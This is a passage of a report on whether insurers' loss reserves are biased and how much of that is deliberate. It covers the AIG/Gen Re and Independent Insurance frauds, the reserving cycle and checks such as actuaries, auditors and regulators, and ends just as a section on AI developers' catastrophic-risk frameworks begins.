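If insurers have opposite motives, their biases can cancel out in an industry average. Suppose 50 financially weak insurers set their reserves 6% too low to look stronger, and 50 profitable ones of the same size set theirs 6% too high to defer tax. The industry's average error is zero, although every insurer is biased.

Errors can cancel within one insurer as well. Davies' *Reserve development in workers' compensation and commercial auto* (2025) reports that US insurers' reserves for workers' compensation keep proving too high and those for commercial vehicles too low. In each of the last eight years, downward revisions to workers' compensation claims added about 14% of that line's premiums to profit. Upward revisions in commercial vehicle insurance cost more than 7% of that line's premiums in nine of the last ten years. At rates of exactly 14%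 and 7%, the two errors would cancel for an insurer with twice as much in commercial vehicle premiums as in workers' compensation premiums, and its total reserve would look accurate. The figures don't show that these errors are deliberate, and they may come from forecasting methods that adapt slowly.

Researchers can avoid some of this cancelling by grouping insurers by incentive before averaging the errors. Grouping doesn't help with an insurer that has both a large tax bill and too little capital, because the two motives may offset each other and leave its total reserve about right. The bias might still show in individual lines of business, if the insurer over-reserves where the tax saving is largest and under-reserves where the capital charge is highest.

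## How much of the bias is deliberate?

Reserve errors can show that insurers' estimates are biased in the direction of their incentives, but not what managers believed when they chose a figure. A manager may have known that the reserve was wrong, been too optimistic, or made the same mistake as everyone else in the market. The error looks much the same in published accounts in all three cases. Courts and regulators can sometimes learn more, because they can demand emails, recorded phone calls and secret contracts.

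### AIG and the borrowed reserve

One of the best-documented frauds involving a loss reserve made the reserve larger. For the third quarter of 2000, American International Group (AIG), a large US insurer, reported the profit analysts expected, but its share price fell. Its loss reserves had dropped by $59 million, and investors worry when reserves don't keep up with new business, because profit may be overstated.

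In *United States v. Ferguson* (2011), a criminal appeal, the Second Circuit described what happened next in the version most favourable to the prosecution. AIG's chief executive, Maurice "Hank" Greenberg, phoned Ronald Ferguson, who ran the reinsurer General Re (Gen Re), and asked to "borrow" between $200 million and $500 million of loss reserves for six to nine months. AIG was Gen Re's largest client. Normally the two sides agree on a deal first and actuaries then calculate the reserve. A Gen Re executive who had worked on hundreds of reinsurance deals had never seen one that started from a target for the reserve.

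The companies used finite reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes on a small, capped amount of risk. This is legal, but US accounting rules let a company book such a deal as reinsurance only if it transfers significant risk. The industry's rule of thumb was that the reinsurer should have a more than 10% chance of losing more than 10% of the contract's limit. If a deal doesn't transfer enough risk, the company must treat the premium as a deposit, which leaves its loss reserves unchanged.

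On paper, AIG acted as the reinsurer. It accepted up to $600 million of Gen Re's claims for a premium of $500 million, so it could lose up to $100 million. In practice it risked nothing:

- Gen Re's Irish subsidiary filled the deal with contracts that included over $300 million already reinsured elsewhere, which made claims above $500 million virtually impossible.
- Gen Re's side kept 98% of the premium and owed AIG only $10 million.
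- Under an unwritten side agreement, AIG would return the $10 million and pay Gen Re a $5 million fee.

AIG used a deal to book $250 million of extra reserves in the last quarter of 2000 and another $250 million in the next quarter. It reported higher reserves in both quarters, when without the deal it would have reported declines. The extra reserves didn't reduce AIG's profit, because they came with a premium of the same size.

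The emails and recordings leave little doubt that several people understood the deal. The executive who drafted the contract wrote that AIG wanted the reserves without any real transfer of risk, and he left the fee out so that AIG would have a document it could book as reinsurance. One of Gen Re's lawyers wrote to his boss, "How AIG books it is between them, their accountants and God." Gen Re itself booked the deal as a deposit.

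A researcher with only the reserve errors could easily have mistaken AIG for a cautious insurer, because a reserve that is never used to pay a claim looks in hindsight like an over-reserve.

### How the AIG cases ended

AIG restated its accounts in 2005. The following year, it agreed to pay the SEC, the US securities regulator, $800 million to settle the allegations without admitting or denying them (SEC, 2006). This was part of a wider settlement of more than $1.6 billion, which also covered matters unrelated to reserves, such as bid rigging.

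Gen Re admitted that its most senior managers had joined a scheme to inflate AIG's reported reserves and had known its purpose, according to the Justice Department's *General Reinsurance Corporation Enters into Agreement Resolving Its Role in Fraudulent Reinsurance* (2010). The company agreed to pay $60.5 million to AIG's shareholders and $31.7 million to federal bodies, partly over other matters.

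The individual cases ended less clearly. In 2008 a jury convicted Ferguson, three other Gen Re executives and one AIG executive, and the judge sentenced them to between one and four years in prison. The appeal court overturned the convictions in 2011 because of two errors by the trial judge, neither of which concerned whether the deal was a sham. He had let prosecutors show charts suggesting that the deal caused a 12% fall in AIG's share price, although AIG had several other scandals at the time, and he had given the jury an incorrect instruction.

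The five never faced a second trial. According to Insurance Journal (2012), in June 2012 they acknowledged that "aspects" of the deal were fraudulent and accepted fines of $100,000 to $250,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after a year of good behaviour.

Prosecutors named Greenberg as a co-conspirator but never charged him. New York State sued him and AIG's former finance chief, Howard Smith, and the case lasted until 2017. Insurance Journal's *Greenberg, New York AG Settle Long-Running Reinsurance Dispute* (2017) reports that the two men gave up $9.9 million in bonuses and acknowledged that AIG's accounts had inaccurately portrayed its loss reserves. The state's attorney general said this settled the "indisputable fact" that Greenberg had orchestrated a misrepresentation. Greenberg's lawyer replied that the statement did not mention fraud, let alone any knowledge of it by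 Greenberg.

Gen Re's admission establishes intent among its senior managers. Greenberg's intent was still in dispute after seven years of criminal proceedings against others and twelve years of civil litigation. If intent is this hard to establish with recorded phone calls, a regression on published accounts is unlikely to establish it.

### The whiteboards at Independent Insurance

Managers at Independent Insurance, once Britain's third-largest property-casualty insurer, committed a simpler fraud by keeping claims from their actuaries. The Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, described the method in its *Final Notice* (2008), which banned Michael Bright, who had run the company, from the industry.

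Independent's written policy was to update each case reserve as soon as new information arrived, and its external actuaries believed that staff were following it. But from about May 1997 the company entered reductions on its computer system and kept many increases on separate lists. It also recorded some new claims with large potential losses on whiteboards and left them off the system. Independent calculated its reserve from the system alone. By 12 April 2001 the lists held £35.3 million of increases and the whiteboards held £42.5 million of claims.

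The shortfall was larger than the missing £77.8 million because Independent estimated its IBNR partly by extrapolating from case reserves. If a chain ladder multiplies reported claims by 1.5, leaving £10 million out of case reserves lowers the estimated final cost by £15 million.

In February 2000 the actuaries asked the finance director, Dennis Lomas, why case reserves in one part of the business were so low. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2008) to Lomas, he said he knew of no change in how the company set them. He also falsely told the staff who kept the lists that he was including those claims in the overall reserve. When the auditors visited, he told staff to "wipe the Whiteboard".

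Bright also signed secret reinsurance contracts. In early 2001 Independent needed reinsurance to support its reserves, and the reinsurers would provide it only if Independent agreed to other contracts that paid them back. Bright signed four of these on 2 March. Three days later he discussed the reinsurance with the group's board without mentioning the four contracts, and signed a letter assuring the auditors that no side agreements existed. The auditors approved the accounts the next day.

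Independent had reported a £22 million result for 2000, but Insurance Journal (2007) puts the true result at a loss of at least £180 million. The company collapsed in June 2001, and Britain's compensation scheme later paid over £366 million, according to Insurance Age's *Serious Fraud Office Indie Trial statement*. In 2007 a jury convicted Bright, Lomas and the deputy managing director, Philip Condon, of conspiracy to defraud. They received sentences of seven, four and three years respectively.

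If the £22 million was a profit, the reported and true results differed by at least £202 million. The claims left off the system amount to less than 40% of that. The reinsurance contracts and the effect on IBNR could account for much of the rest, though ordinary estimating errors may have contributed.

Judge Rivlin accepted that the fraud had begun "almost imperceptibly and in a relatively minor way". When staff reviewed case reserves in 1997, Bright told them to enter the reductions at once but questioned whether the increases were valid. A manager who thinks claims staff are too pessimistic could do that in good faith, and the reserve would still end up too low. The judge found that Bright was determinedly dishonest from November 1998. For the first year or so, an outsider could not have told whether he was deceiving people or was just too optimistic.

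The two cases prove that managers sometimes falsify reserves, but they can't show how often, because investigators mostly examine companies that have collapsed or already attracted suspicion. A manager who under-reserves by a few per cent and then has good luck with claims will probably never be investigated.

### HIH: no margin and little challenge

HIH, a large Australian insurer, failed in March 2001, three months before Independent, and the cause was again a reserve that was far too low. But the HIH Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2003, blamed bad management much more than fraud.

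HIH booked its actuaries' central estimate and added no margin for error. An insurer that does this hasn't under-reserved in the sense used here, since a sound central estimate is about as likely to prove too high as too low. But it has no protection if the estimate is wrong, and HIH's estimates were badly wrong. The commission also criticised the board for rarely challenging the company's founder and senior managers.

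The contrast with Independent isn't perfect, because the commission also examined reinsurance contracts that had made HIH's results look better than they were, and HIH's founder later went to prison for offences that included misleading investors. But HIH's basic mistake didn't require a conspiracy. Its directors could see that the reserve had no margin, whereas Independent's directors and actuaries couldn't see the claims on the whiteboards.

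### Optimistic executives

An optimistic manager can set a reserve too low without being dishonest, by choosing a low figure from the actuary's range. To study this, researchers need a sign of optimism that doesn't come from the reserve itself.

Berry-Stölzle, Eastman and Xu examined overconfident chief executives in a 2018 study of insurers' reserves. One common sign of overconfidence is holding on to share options after they become valuable. Chief executives' pay and careers already depend on the company, so they have good reason to cash in their options, and one who doesn't is probably very confident that the share price will rise further.

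Executives' stock options could help distinguish optimism from deceit. A manager who knows that a low reserve is inflating profits should want to cash in before the correction, while one who believes in the reserve has no reason to hurry. Eckles and Halek found under-reserving by executives who cashed in their options, which fits deceit better than optimism. Under-reserving by executives who kept their options would suggest optimism. Neither pattern is conclusive, since an honest executive may sell to buy a house and a dishonest one may hold on to avoid suspicion.

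Eastman has also studied reserve errors associated with individual executives. If an insurer's errors change when a new executive arrives, that person's judgment probably affects the reserve. But an executive's consistent errors could come from optimism or from a willingness to skew the figures, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the bias is deliberate.

Optimism is also hard to separate from self-interest. A manager whose bonus depends on a low reserve may accept good news about claims quickly and demand more proof of bad news, as Bright did in 1997. The manager may sincerely believe the resulting estimate, but its errors would still favor the bonus, as they would if the manager had lied.

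### The reserving cycle

Some errors affect nearly every insurer at once, which makes individual temperament or deceit an unlikely explanation. Insurance prices rise and fall over several years. Insurers compete for customers by cutting prices when they have plenty of capital, then raise prices after heavy losses. Their first estimates of their claims tend to be too low when prices are low and too high when prices are high. Actuaries call this the reserving cycle.

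In *The Cycle Survival Kit*, Archer-Lock, Fisher and colleagues looked for the cycle in British insurers' regulatory returns from 1985 to 2001 by comparing the industry's first estimate of the total cost of each year's business with its latest one. For business recorded by accident year, first estimates were too high by the most for 1993 and too low by the most around 1989 and 1999, much as in the United States. In a separate part of the market, mostly large commercial risks insured in London, the errors exceeded 30% in both directions.

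The cycle also appeared in estimates made without human judgment. Archer-Lock and colleagues applied the chain ladder and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method to the industry's figures by fixed rules, and many of the resulting estimates also swung between too high and too low. In marine insurance, the insurers' own estimates swung less than the chain ladder's. If managers had caused the cycle by manipulating their reserves, most of it should have disappeared when fixed rules replaced their judgment.

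The marine comparison doesn't rule out deliberate bias by managers. Archer-Lock and colleagues list deliberate departures from the best estimate as a possible cause but did not investigate them. They also suggest that insurers may set generous case reserves when prices are high and they can afford to, and do the opposite when prices are low. The chain ladder, applied to those case reserves, would then pass on the manipulation and produce a cycle too.

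### Why prices mislead actuaries

One possible reason for the cycle is that claims from years when premiums are low take longer to emerge. Insurers competing hard often loosen their policy terms, which can lead to longer disputes. The chain ladder method relies on past claims growth, so its projections then level off too early. In British liability insurance, claims from unprofitable years did take longer to develop, but Archer-Lock and colleagues did not consider the evidence strong enough to confirm this explanation.

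The evidence about price indices is better. Early in a policy year, few claims have arrived, so actuaries rely on an expected loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), which they take from earlier years and adjust for changes in price. If the price index understates how far prices have moved, the estimate will be wrong in a predictable direction.

Suppose an insurer covers the same customers every year and their claims always cost 70. It charges 100 in a normal year, 30% less in a cheap year and 30% more in an expensive one. The index records only half of each change.

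| | Cheap year | Normal year | Expensive year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium charged | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Premium implied by the index | 85 | 100 | 115 |
| Expected loss ratio (70 divided by the line above) | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| First estimate of claims (ratio times premium charged) | 58 | 70 | 79 |
| Claims | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first estimate is 18% too low in the year when insurance is cheap and 13% too high in the year when it is expensive, although the actuary honestly applied the same method both times. A real actuary would find the mistake harder to see because the number of customers also changes, so total premiums can fall either because prices fell or because there are fewer customers.

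To see whether real indices behave like this, Archer-Lock and colleagues compared those of Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, with projected results since 1993. In all 14 comparisons, which covered seven types of insurance in two currencies, the results swung more widely than the index implied. For policies sold to banks and priced in dollars, claims ranged from 40% to 204% of premiums, while the index implied a range of 72% to 141%. Archer-Lock and colleagues suggest that actuaries could multiply the swings in an index by 1.5 to 2. However, each comparison covers only 11 years, and a few expensive claims could explain part of the difference.

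The index can also make the calculation too optimistic, because much of the information comes from the underwriters who set the prices. An underwriter has reason to understate a price cut. Underwriters also have reason to be cautious when prices rise, since a good result that later improves is easier to explain than an excellent one that later disappoints. Archer-Lock and colleagues note that the resulting bias can be intentional or unintentional.

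Errors made this way persist. If the actuary starts from last year's expected loss ratio and it was too low, this year's will also be too low until enough claims arrive to correct both. *Ignorance of Crowds* describes a long under-estimate from 1997 to 2001 that fits this account. But persistence doesn't show that an error was honest, because a manager who hides a shortfall has to keep hiding it, as Independent's managers did for years.

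### Revisions to old estimates

From 1990 to 2011, US insurers tended to add to their reserves for earlier years when prices were rising and release them when prices were falling, according to a 2013 A.M. Best study described in the trade publication Carrier Management. The correlation between these revisions and a rough measure of price changes was 0.79.

The cycle in first estimates would produce this pattern by itself. Insurers under-reserve when prices are low and discover the shortfall a few years later, when prices may be rising. But the revisions could also push prices up, because insurers that add to their reserves use up capital and learn that they have been charging too little. Managers may also time their revisions to smooth profits. The correlation weakened to 0.64 when A.M. Best shifted one series forward by a year and to 0.67 when it shifted the series back by a year, so the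 timing doesn't show whether revisions or prices moved first.

The correlation was higher for stock companies (0.74) than for mutuals (0.61). Pressure from shareholders might explain part of that gap, but with 22 years of data it could easily be chance. The correlation varied more by type of business, from −0.03 for commercial property to 0.77 for commercial casualty and 0.85 for surplus lines, which cover unusual or hard-to-place risks. The cost of damage to buildings is usually clear sooner than the cost of a lawsuit, so insurers have less time to be wrong about it and managers have less room to bias the estimate.

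### The results for 2025

In the 2025 revisions described earlier, US insurers raised their reserve estimates by $7.30 billion in the main general liability line and lowered them by $20.0 billion across all lines, so their earlier estimates had erred in both directions at once.

According to Insurance Journal, William Wilt of Assured Research estimates that the industry's reserves were still $20.7 billion too high at the end of 2025, even after insurers had released $20.0 billion. The excess was $2.0 billion a year earlier and is now about 2% of the industry's reserves. His estimate leaves out accident years before 2012, where old liability claims could still prove expensive.

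| Wilt's estimate, $ billion | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 2.0 too high | 20.7 too high |
| Private car liability | 1.9 too high | 12.0 too high |
| Main general liability line | 15.0 too low | 12.5 too low |

Car insurance fits the reserving cycle well. Insurers raised prices sharply in 2022 and 2023, and claims then fell in 2024 and 2025, partly because drivers became reluctant to report small accidents. For accident year 2025, insurers booked claims at 74.3% of premiums, but Wilt expects them to come to 71.0%. Insurers may also not want to lower the figure quickly, since Wilt expects lower estimates to make price cuts more likely.

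In liability insurance, insurers appear to have misjudged claims more than prices. Wilt places $10.5 billion of the $12.5 billion shortfall in accident years 2021 to 2024. If his cost estimate had not changed, the $7.30 billion insurers added to reserves would have cut the shortfall from $15.0 billion to less than $8 billion. It fell only to $12.5 billion, which suggests the expected cost kept rising during the year. The comparison is rough, because some of the $7.30 billion may belong to years before 2012.

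Wilt's figures are also estimates, and they may turn out to be wrong as the claims are settled. Even if they are right, we can't tell from them whether managers made the errors deliberately.

### What counts as evidence of intent

Failed insurers have often under-reserved, but the recorded causes of their failures also don't show whether they did so deliberately. A.M. Best attributes 42% of insolvencies in one study to deficient reserves or inadequate pricing, compared with 37.2% in the study described earlier. That category would cover both Independent, whose managers hid claims, and HIH, whose managers largely seem to have believed their own figures.

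The clearest proof of intent is evidence that managers had a better figure than the one they booked. Independent had the better figure on its lists and whiteboards, and Gen Re's managers knew that the side agreement removed AIG's risk. The studies that cover many insurers have no such evidence.

Some of those studies can still show deliberate choice, where reserves respond to something unrelated to claims. For example, private insurers' reserves fell relative to those of public insurers after the 2012 rule on doubtful tax deductions. The private insurers' managers may not have lied, since they could have moved their estimates from one end of a reasonable range to the other. Zhang's finding that mutuals reserve more when their investments do well is weaker evidence of deliberate choice.

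Other findings show only that reserves are systematically biased. Weak insurers under-reserve more, but an honest underestimate can cause the weakness. The reserving cycle appears even when formulas rather than managers set the reserves, and errors persist whether or not anyone is hiding them. The bias in these cases may be deliberate, but the data would look similar if it weren't.

Nobody can say what share of the bias is deliberate, but the sums involved suggest that shared mistakes can matter more than proven fraud. The AIG deal created $500 million of false reserves, and Independent's managers kept about £78 million of claims off the system. The US reserve shortfall of 1997 to 2001 exceeded $30 billion, and slow-moving actuarial methods could explain much of it.

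## Which checks reduce the bias?

If an outside reviewer finds that a reserve is too low and the insurer raises it, policyholders are safer whether the managers lied or made a mistake, so nobody has to prove which. In the United States, an appointed actuary signs an opinion on the reserve, an auditor examines the accounts, state regulators inspect the company every few years, and the insurer's own directors supervise its managers.

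### What the appointed actuary signs

The insurer's board appoints the actuary, who must give one of five types of opinion. According to the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook*, actuaries nearly always conclude that the reserve is reasonable. Regulators therefore learn little from the opinion alone, and more from a confidential summary with the underlying figures.

The actuary must also state how large a shortfall would be material and whether there is a significant risk of one. If the actuary sees no significant risk, but 10% of the reserve exceeds the insurer's cushion above the first risk-based capital threshold, regulators should ask why. Regulators would have reason to ask this about the invented insurer that cut its reserve from 60 to 55. Its reported surplus of 25 is only about 1 above its threshold of about 24, while 10% of its reserve is 5.5.

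Actuaries often rely on an officer of the company to prepare the data. The actuaries state whether they reconciled the data to Schedule P, a part of the company's filing that the auditor tests. But reconciling the two doesn't reveal a claim that is missing from both. Independent's managers misled their outside actuaries by keeping claims off the system.

Regulators who still have doubts about an insurer's reserves can hire an independent actuary or order a targeted examination. But very small insurers don't need an actuarial opinion on their reserves, and others can ask for an exemption because of financial hardship. Unless the state refuses, some of the insurers with the most reason to under-reserve may therefore have no opinion.

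The appointed actuary can be an employee of the insurer. According to Weiss and colleagues, the NAIC discussed requiring independence but only required insurers to disclose the relationship. Since 1992, professional rules for auditors have required a further external review when an employee certifies the reserve, but the public can't see whether the auditor used its own actuary. Employees certified about 60% of US reserves by value from 1999 to 2010. They did so at only 28% of the insurers Weiss and colleagues studied, which suggests that large insurers use them more. The share was 52% at listed companies, 17% at mutuals and 9% at private stock companies.

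### Opinions before insolvencies

New York began requiring opinions on loss reserves in 1981, and by 1989, 24 states required them for at least some insurers. The NAIC's guidelines at the time let company officers declare themselves competent to sign. Starting with the 1990 accounts, the NAIC required nearly all insurers to have a qualified actuary give the opinion.

That year the American Academy of Actuaries' *Study of Insurance Company Insolvencies from 1969-87* (1990) examined what the earlier opinions had achieved. The Academy sent state examiners a questionnaire about each of 153 insolvent insurers and received answers for 105. For 81 of those insurers, nobody had given an opinion, often because the state didn't yet require one. Examiners named under-reserving as a cause in 46 of the 79 insolvencies they could explain, and mismanagement in 32.

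Examiners reported for only nine insurers whether the actuary or other signer had qualified the opinion. Four opinions contained a reservation and five didn't, so at least five insurers failed after receiving a clean opinion. Those five opinions may still have been right, because an insurer with a reasonable reserve can fail through fraud or because its reinsurers don't pay. The Academy didn't compare the reservations in the other four opinions with the causes of failure, and examiners blamed under-reserving in only one of those four cases.

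The examiners also identified who had signed 20 of the opinions. They blamed under-reserving for five of the 11 failures where an actuary had signed and for one of the nine where someone else had. The Academy suggests this is because insurers with doubtful reserves were more likely to hire an actuary. That is plausible, but a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the type of signer made no difference.

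A study of insurer failures can't count the failures that actuarial opinions prevented. If an actuary persuades an insurer to raise its reserve and the insurer survives, the study leaves it out. The Academy mentions anecdotal evidence that this happens, though as the actuaries' professional body it has an interest in that conclusion. A better test would compare insurers in states that began requiring opinions at different times during the 1980s. It would work only for small insurers, because nearly all large ones operated in at least one state that already required an opinion.

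### Employees and outside actuaries

Weiss and her co-authors were the first to test whether US insurers' reserve errors differ when an employee certifies the reserve. They used 7,455 annual observations from 1999 to 2010 and counted an insurer as weak if it had four or more unusual IRIS ratios. Weak insurers under-reserved by an average of 7.3% of assets, while healthy ones over-reserved by 3.7%. They analysed the two groups separately because statistical tests showed that the groups responded differently to incentives.

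Insurers with in-house actuaries differ from other insurers in size and type of business. To allow for this, Weiss and her co-authors used each insurer's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to use an in-house actuary. They then paired each observation with an in-house actuary to a similar one with an outside actuary and the same type of owner, which produced 1,411 pairs.

The table shows how reserve errors, as a percentage of assets, differed between insurers with in-house actuaries and those with outside actuaries. A negative figure means that insurers with in-house actuaries under-reserved more or over-reserved less. The figures for listed insurers are for the period before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts.

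| Type of insurer | Matched sample | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, unlisted | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| Weak, listed | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Healthy, unlisted | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Healthy, listed | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The difference is largest at weak insurers without a stock market listing. For a weak insurer of average size, a difference of 3% of assets is about $19 million, or roughly 5% of its reserve and 7% of its surplus. That could help a troubled insurer pass a solvency test. At healthy insurers, the difference is statistically clear but too small to matter much.

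Weiss and her co-authors expected investors to make employees of listed companies more careful, and the matched sample supports this. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 1,411 pairs. Splitting the sample into weak and healthy insurers broke up many of the pairs, because a weak insurer's match could be healthy. Of the 573 weak observations in the matched sample, only about 170 came from unlisted insurers. The definition of weakness is also imperfect, because an insurer with four unusual ratios would count as healthy if it under-reserved enough to reduce them to three.

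A 2012 study of Canadian insurers by Kelly, Kleffner and Li seems to conflict with this, since they found no significant link between in-house actuaries and the size of reserve errors. But they ignored the direction of the errors, so their study measures accuracy rather than bias. Suppose an outside actuary's two estimates are 6 too high and 6 too low, while an employee's are 2 too high and 10 too low. Both miss by 6 on average, but only the employee's estimates are too low on average, by 4. Employees may know the business better but also face more pressure from managers, which could make them just as accurate but more biased.

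Some in-house actuaries are also officers of the company, who help run it and may share other managers' incentives. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) compared these officers with other in-house actuaries over three years. Its sample contains no outside actuaries, so it can't show whether having an employee sign makes a difference. Weiss and her co-authors included outside actuaries but couldn't separate officers from more junior employees. If pressure from managers causes the under-reserving, a study covering all three groups should find the most under-reserving at weak insurers whose actuary is an officer.

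### Auditors need actuaries

In 1996, Petroni and Beasley found no evidence that insurers audited by one of the eight largest accounting firms had more accurate reserves, although large firms have reputations to protect and so might be expected to challenge a biased reserve.

Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, used the reserves of 465 insurers to test whether struggling companies under-reserved less with some pairings of auditor and actuary than with others. According to Eastman, large auditors were less effective when they worked with actuaries from outside the big accounting firms. An auditor who doesn't understand loss reserves may have no grounds to reject the insurer's figure.

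Petroni and Beasley measured accuracy, while Gaver and Paterson looked at under-reserving among weak insurers, where bias is most likely. A good auditor might reduce that bias without changing the average size of errors across all insurers much. But a manager who plans to under-reserve may avoid hiring a demanding auditor and actuary, which would produce Gaver and Paterson's result even if auditors and actuaries had no effect on reserves.

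Gaver and Paterson (2007) found no sign that auditors were lenient with insurers that paid a large share of their fees. Auditors were tougher on financially weak insurers that provided much of their business, perhaps because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation if an important client failed.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires senior managers of listed companies to personally certify the company's accounts. It also increased penalties for fraud and strengthened auditors' independence.

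*Personal vs. Corporate Goals* (Fiordelisi, Meles and colleagues, 2013) studied 54 listed insurers and concluded that the act reduced under-reserving. In a matched sample, Weiss and her co-authors found that weak listed insurers with outside actuaries raised their reserves by 1.3% of assets after the act, while those with in-house actuaries didn't change theirs. In the full sample, reserves rose by about 3% of assets with either kind of actuary, so the claim that the act didn't influence in-house actuaries depends on the matching.

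Other studies found that the act had no effect. Carrier Management reports that researchers from Illinois State University and the consultancy Pinnacle Actuarial Resources saw the same persistent patterns in reserve errors before and after the act. Weiss and her co-authors also cite a 2020 study in which Ma and Pope compared the change in reserve accuracy at companies affected by the act with the change at others (a difference-in-differences design). The study found that listed insurers' reserves didn't become more accurate.

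The act's effect is hard to isolate because the reserving cycle was turning at the same time. In the data Weiss and her co-authors used, the average reserve was too low by 3.5% of assets in 2001 and by 0.3% in 2003, and too high by 3.0% in 2005. Fiordelisi and his co-authors studied only listed insurers, so they couldn't compare the change with any change at unlisted ones. They also judged reserves by what insurers had paid after five years, which leaves out claims still open then.

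Ma and Pope's design handles the cycle better. It could still miss an effect if unlisted insurers copied the reforms. Other research cited by Weiss and her co-authors found that large private insurers did make their boards more independent after 2002.

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing caution with accuracy. Weiss and her co-authors report that after the act, weak listed insurers under-reserved less, which made their errors smaller, while healthy ones over-reserved more, which made theirs larger. Averaging the two groups could show no change in accuracy even if the act had made both more cautious. Higher reserves protect policyholders, but at a healthy insurer they may just add to an existing bias.

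### Boards and audit committees

*Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance* (Eckles, Halek and colleagues, 2011) tested whether some boards restrain managers better than others, using 213 annual observations of listed insurers from 1992 to 2000. Board size, the share of outside directors and whether the chief executive also chaired the board had no direct effect on reserve errors.

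They then asked whether the board affected the link between reserves and pay. They expected less supervision from boards that met at least two of three conditions: more members than the median, a smaller share of outsiders than the median, and a chief executive as chair. Under those boards, a 10-percentage-point increase in the bonus share of pay went with extra over-reserving equal to 4.2% of assets. Under the other boards the figure was 1.0%, which could easily be chance. The difference was no longer clear when they divided errors by the later estimate of the reserve instead of by assets.

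For 2001 to 2004, they found weaker links between pay and reserves overall, and they cautiously suggest that tighter regulation helped. But they had only 98 observations for this period, and the results by type of board reversed. Bonuses were now clearly linked to over-reserving under the boards that should have supervised managers better, with no clear link under the others. This reversal is hard to explain if board structure restrained managers.

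The evidence is more consistent for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts. The NAIC revised its model rule in 2006 to require these committees at most insurers, including mutuals and private companies. Hsu, Huang and Lai (2019), in *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics*, found that insurers reserved more conservatively when the committees were larger, met more often and had more members with accounting expertise. But a cautious insurer may both appoint an active committee and set high reserves, so the committee may not be the cause. The finding also doesn't show whether the higher reserves were closer to the eventual cost of claims.

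### Inspections by regulators

Regulators, unlike auditors, can suspend or revoke an insurer's licence. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes research which found that insurers' reserves became much more conservative in the year regulators examined their accounts and the two years after.

Hsu and her co-authors instead describe regulators as generally ineffective at preventing reserve manipulation, citing Gaver and Paterson's 2004 study of the IRIS screen. The two findings are compatible, because examiners can do more than calculate ratios. They can, for example, open the claim files and ask why a figure is so low.

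Routine examinations are also useful evidence because insurers don't choose when they happen. But regulators order extra examinations of companies that worry them, and those companies may be about to raise their reserves anyway as bad news about old claims arrives. A study limited to routine examinations would be more convincing, especially if it found that insurers' extra caution faded with time after an examination.

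### Forecasts that managers don't control

Auditors and regulators could also compare the reserve with a machine-learning model's forecast. In 2020, Ding and co-authors trained such models on insurers' past data. The models predicted losses more accurately than managers had in four of the five lines of insurance studied.

This shows that managers' estimates could be improved, but not how much of the improvement came from removing bias, because a model may simply be better at forecasting. Taking managers out of the calculation also doesn't guarantee an unbiased result, as Van Oirbeek's chain-ladder forecasts showed.

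An auditor using such a model would also have to decide when a gap between its estimate and the managers' justifies a challenge. Managers could defend the gap as an adjustment for changes they expect, and the auditor can't test that claim with a model trained on past data.

### When insurers choose their own checkers

Most of these studies compare insurers that chose different checkers, so existing differences between the insurers could explain the results. Suppose 50 of 100 weak insurers have managers who intend to under-reserve by 5% of assets, and the other 50 reserve honestly. Forty of the first group use in-house actuaries because the managers think they will be easier to influence, and 20 of the second group also use in-house actuaries. Even if the actuaries have no effect on reserves, insurers with in-house actuaries will under-reserve by 3.3% of assets on average, and those with outside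 actuaries by 1.3%.

Matching insurers by size and type of business doesn't solve this, because a manager's intentions aren't in the data. The problem can also make a good checker look useless. If insurers with doubtful reserves tend to hire actuaries, as the Academy suggested, failures from under-reserving will be more common among companies where an actuary signed the reserve opinion.

In *The impact of monitor choice on insurer loss reserves*, Bisco, McCullough and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for the fact that insurers choose their own auditor and actuary by modelling that choice. Such a correction is most reliable when it uses a factor that affects the choice but not the reserve, which might include the distance to the nearest large actuarial firm.

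The best evidence for any check comes from the 2012 rule on doubtful tax deductions, which insurers had no choice but to follow. The table ranks the checks by how strong the evidence is that they reduce bias, not by how well they work.

| Check | Main evidence | Did insurers choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stricter rule on doubtful tax deductions | Private insurers changed more than listed ones after 2012 | No |
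| 2. Regulators' examinations | Reserves rose during and after inspections | Not for routine ones |
| 3. Outside actuaries at weak, unlisted insurers | Less under-reserving than at similar insurers with in-house actuaries | Yes |
| 4. Large auditors working with expert actuaries | Less under-reserving at struggling insurers | Yes |
| 5. Active audit committees | Higher reserves, but not necessarily more accurate ones | Mostly |
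| 6. Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Conflicting results during a turn in the reserving cycle | No, unless they delisted |
| 7. Board structure | No direct effect, and an indirect one that later reversed | Yes |

The table omits the appointed actuary's opinion because nearly every US insurer must now have one, so there are almost no comparable insurers without it. It also omits machine-learning forecasts because Ding and co-authors tested their accuracy, not whether managers set less biased reserves when an auditor used them.

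## How do AI developers estimate their own catastrophic risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments of whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. They then usually describe the remaining risk in words such as "low" or "very low" rather than as a probability.

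Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework for such assessments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did.

### From test results to a verdict

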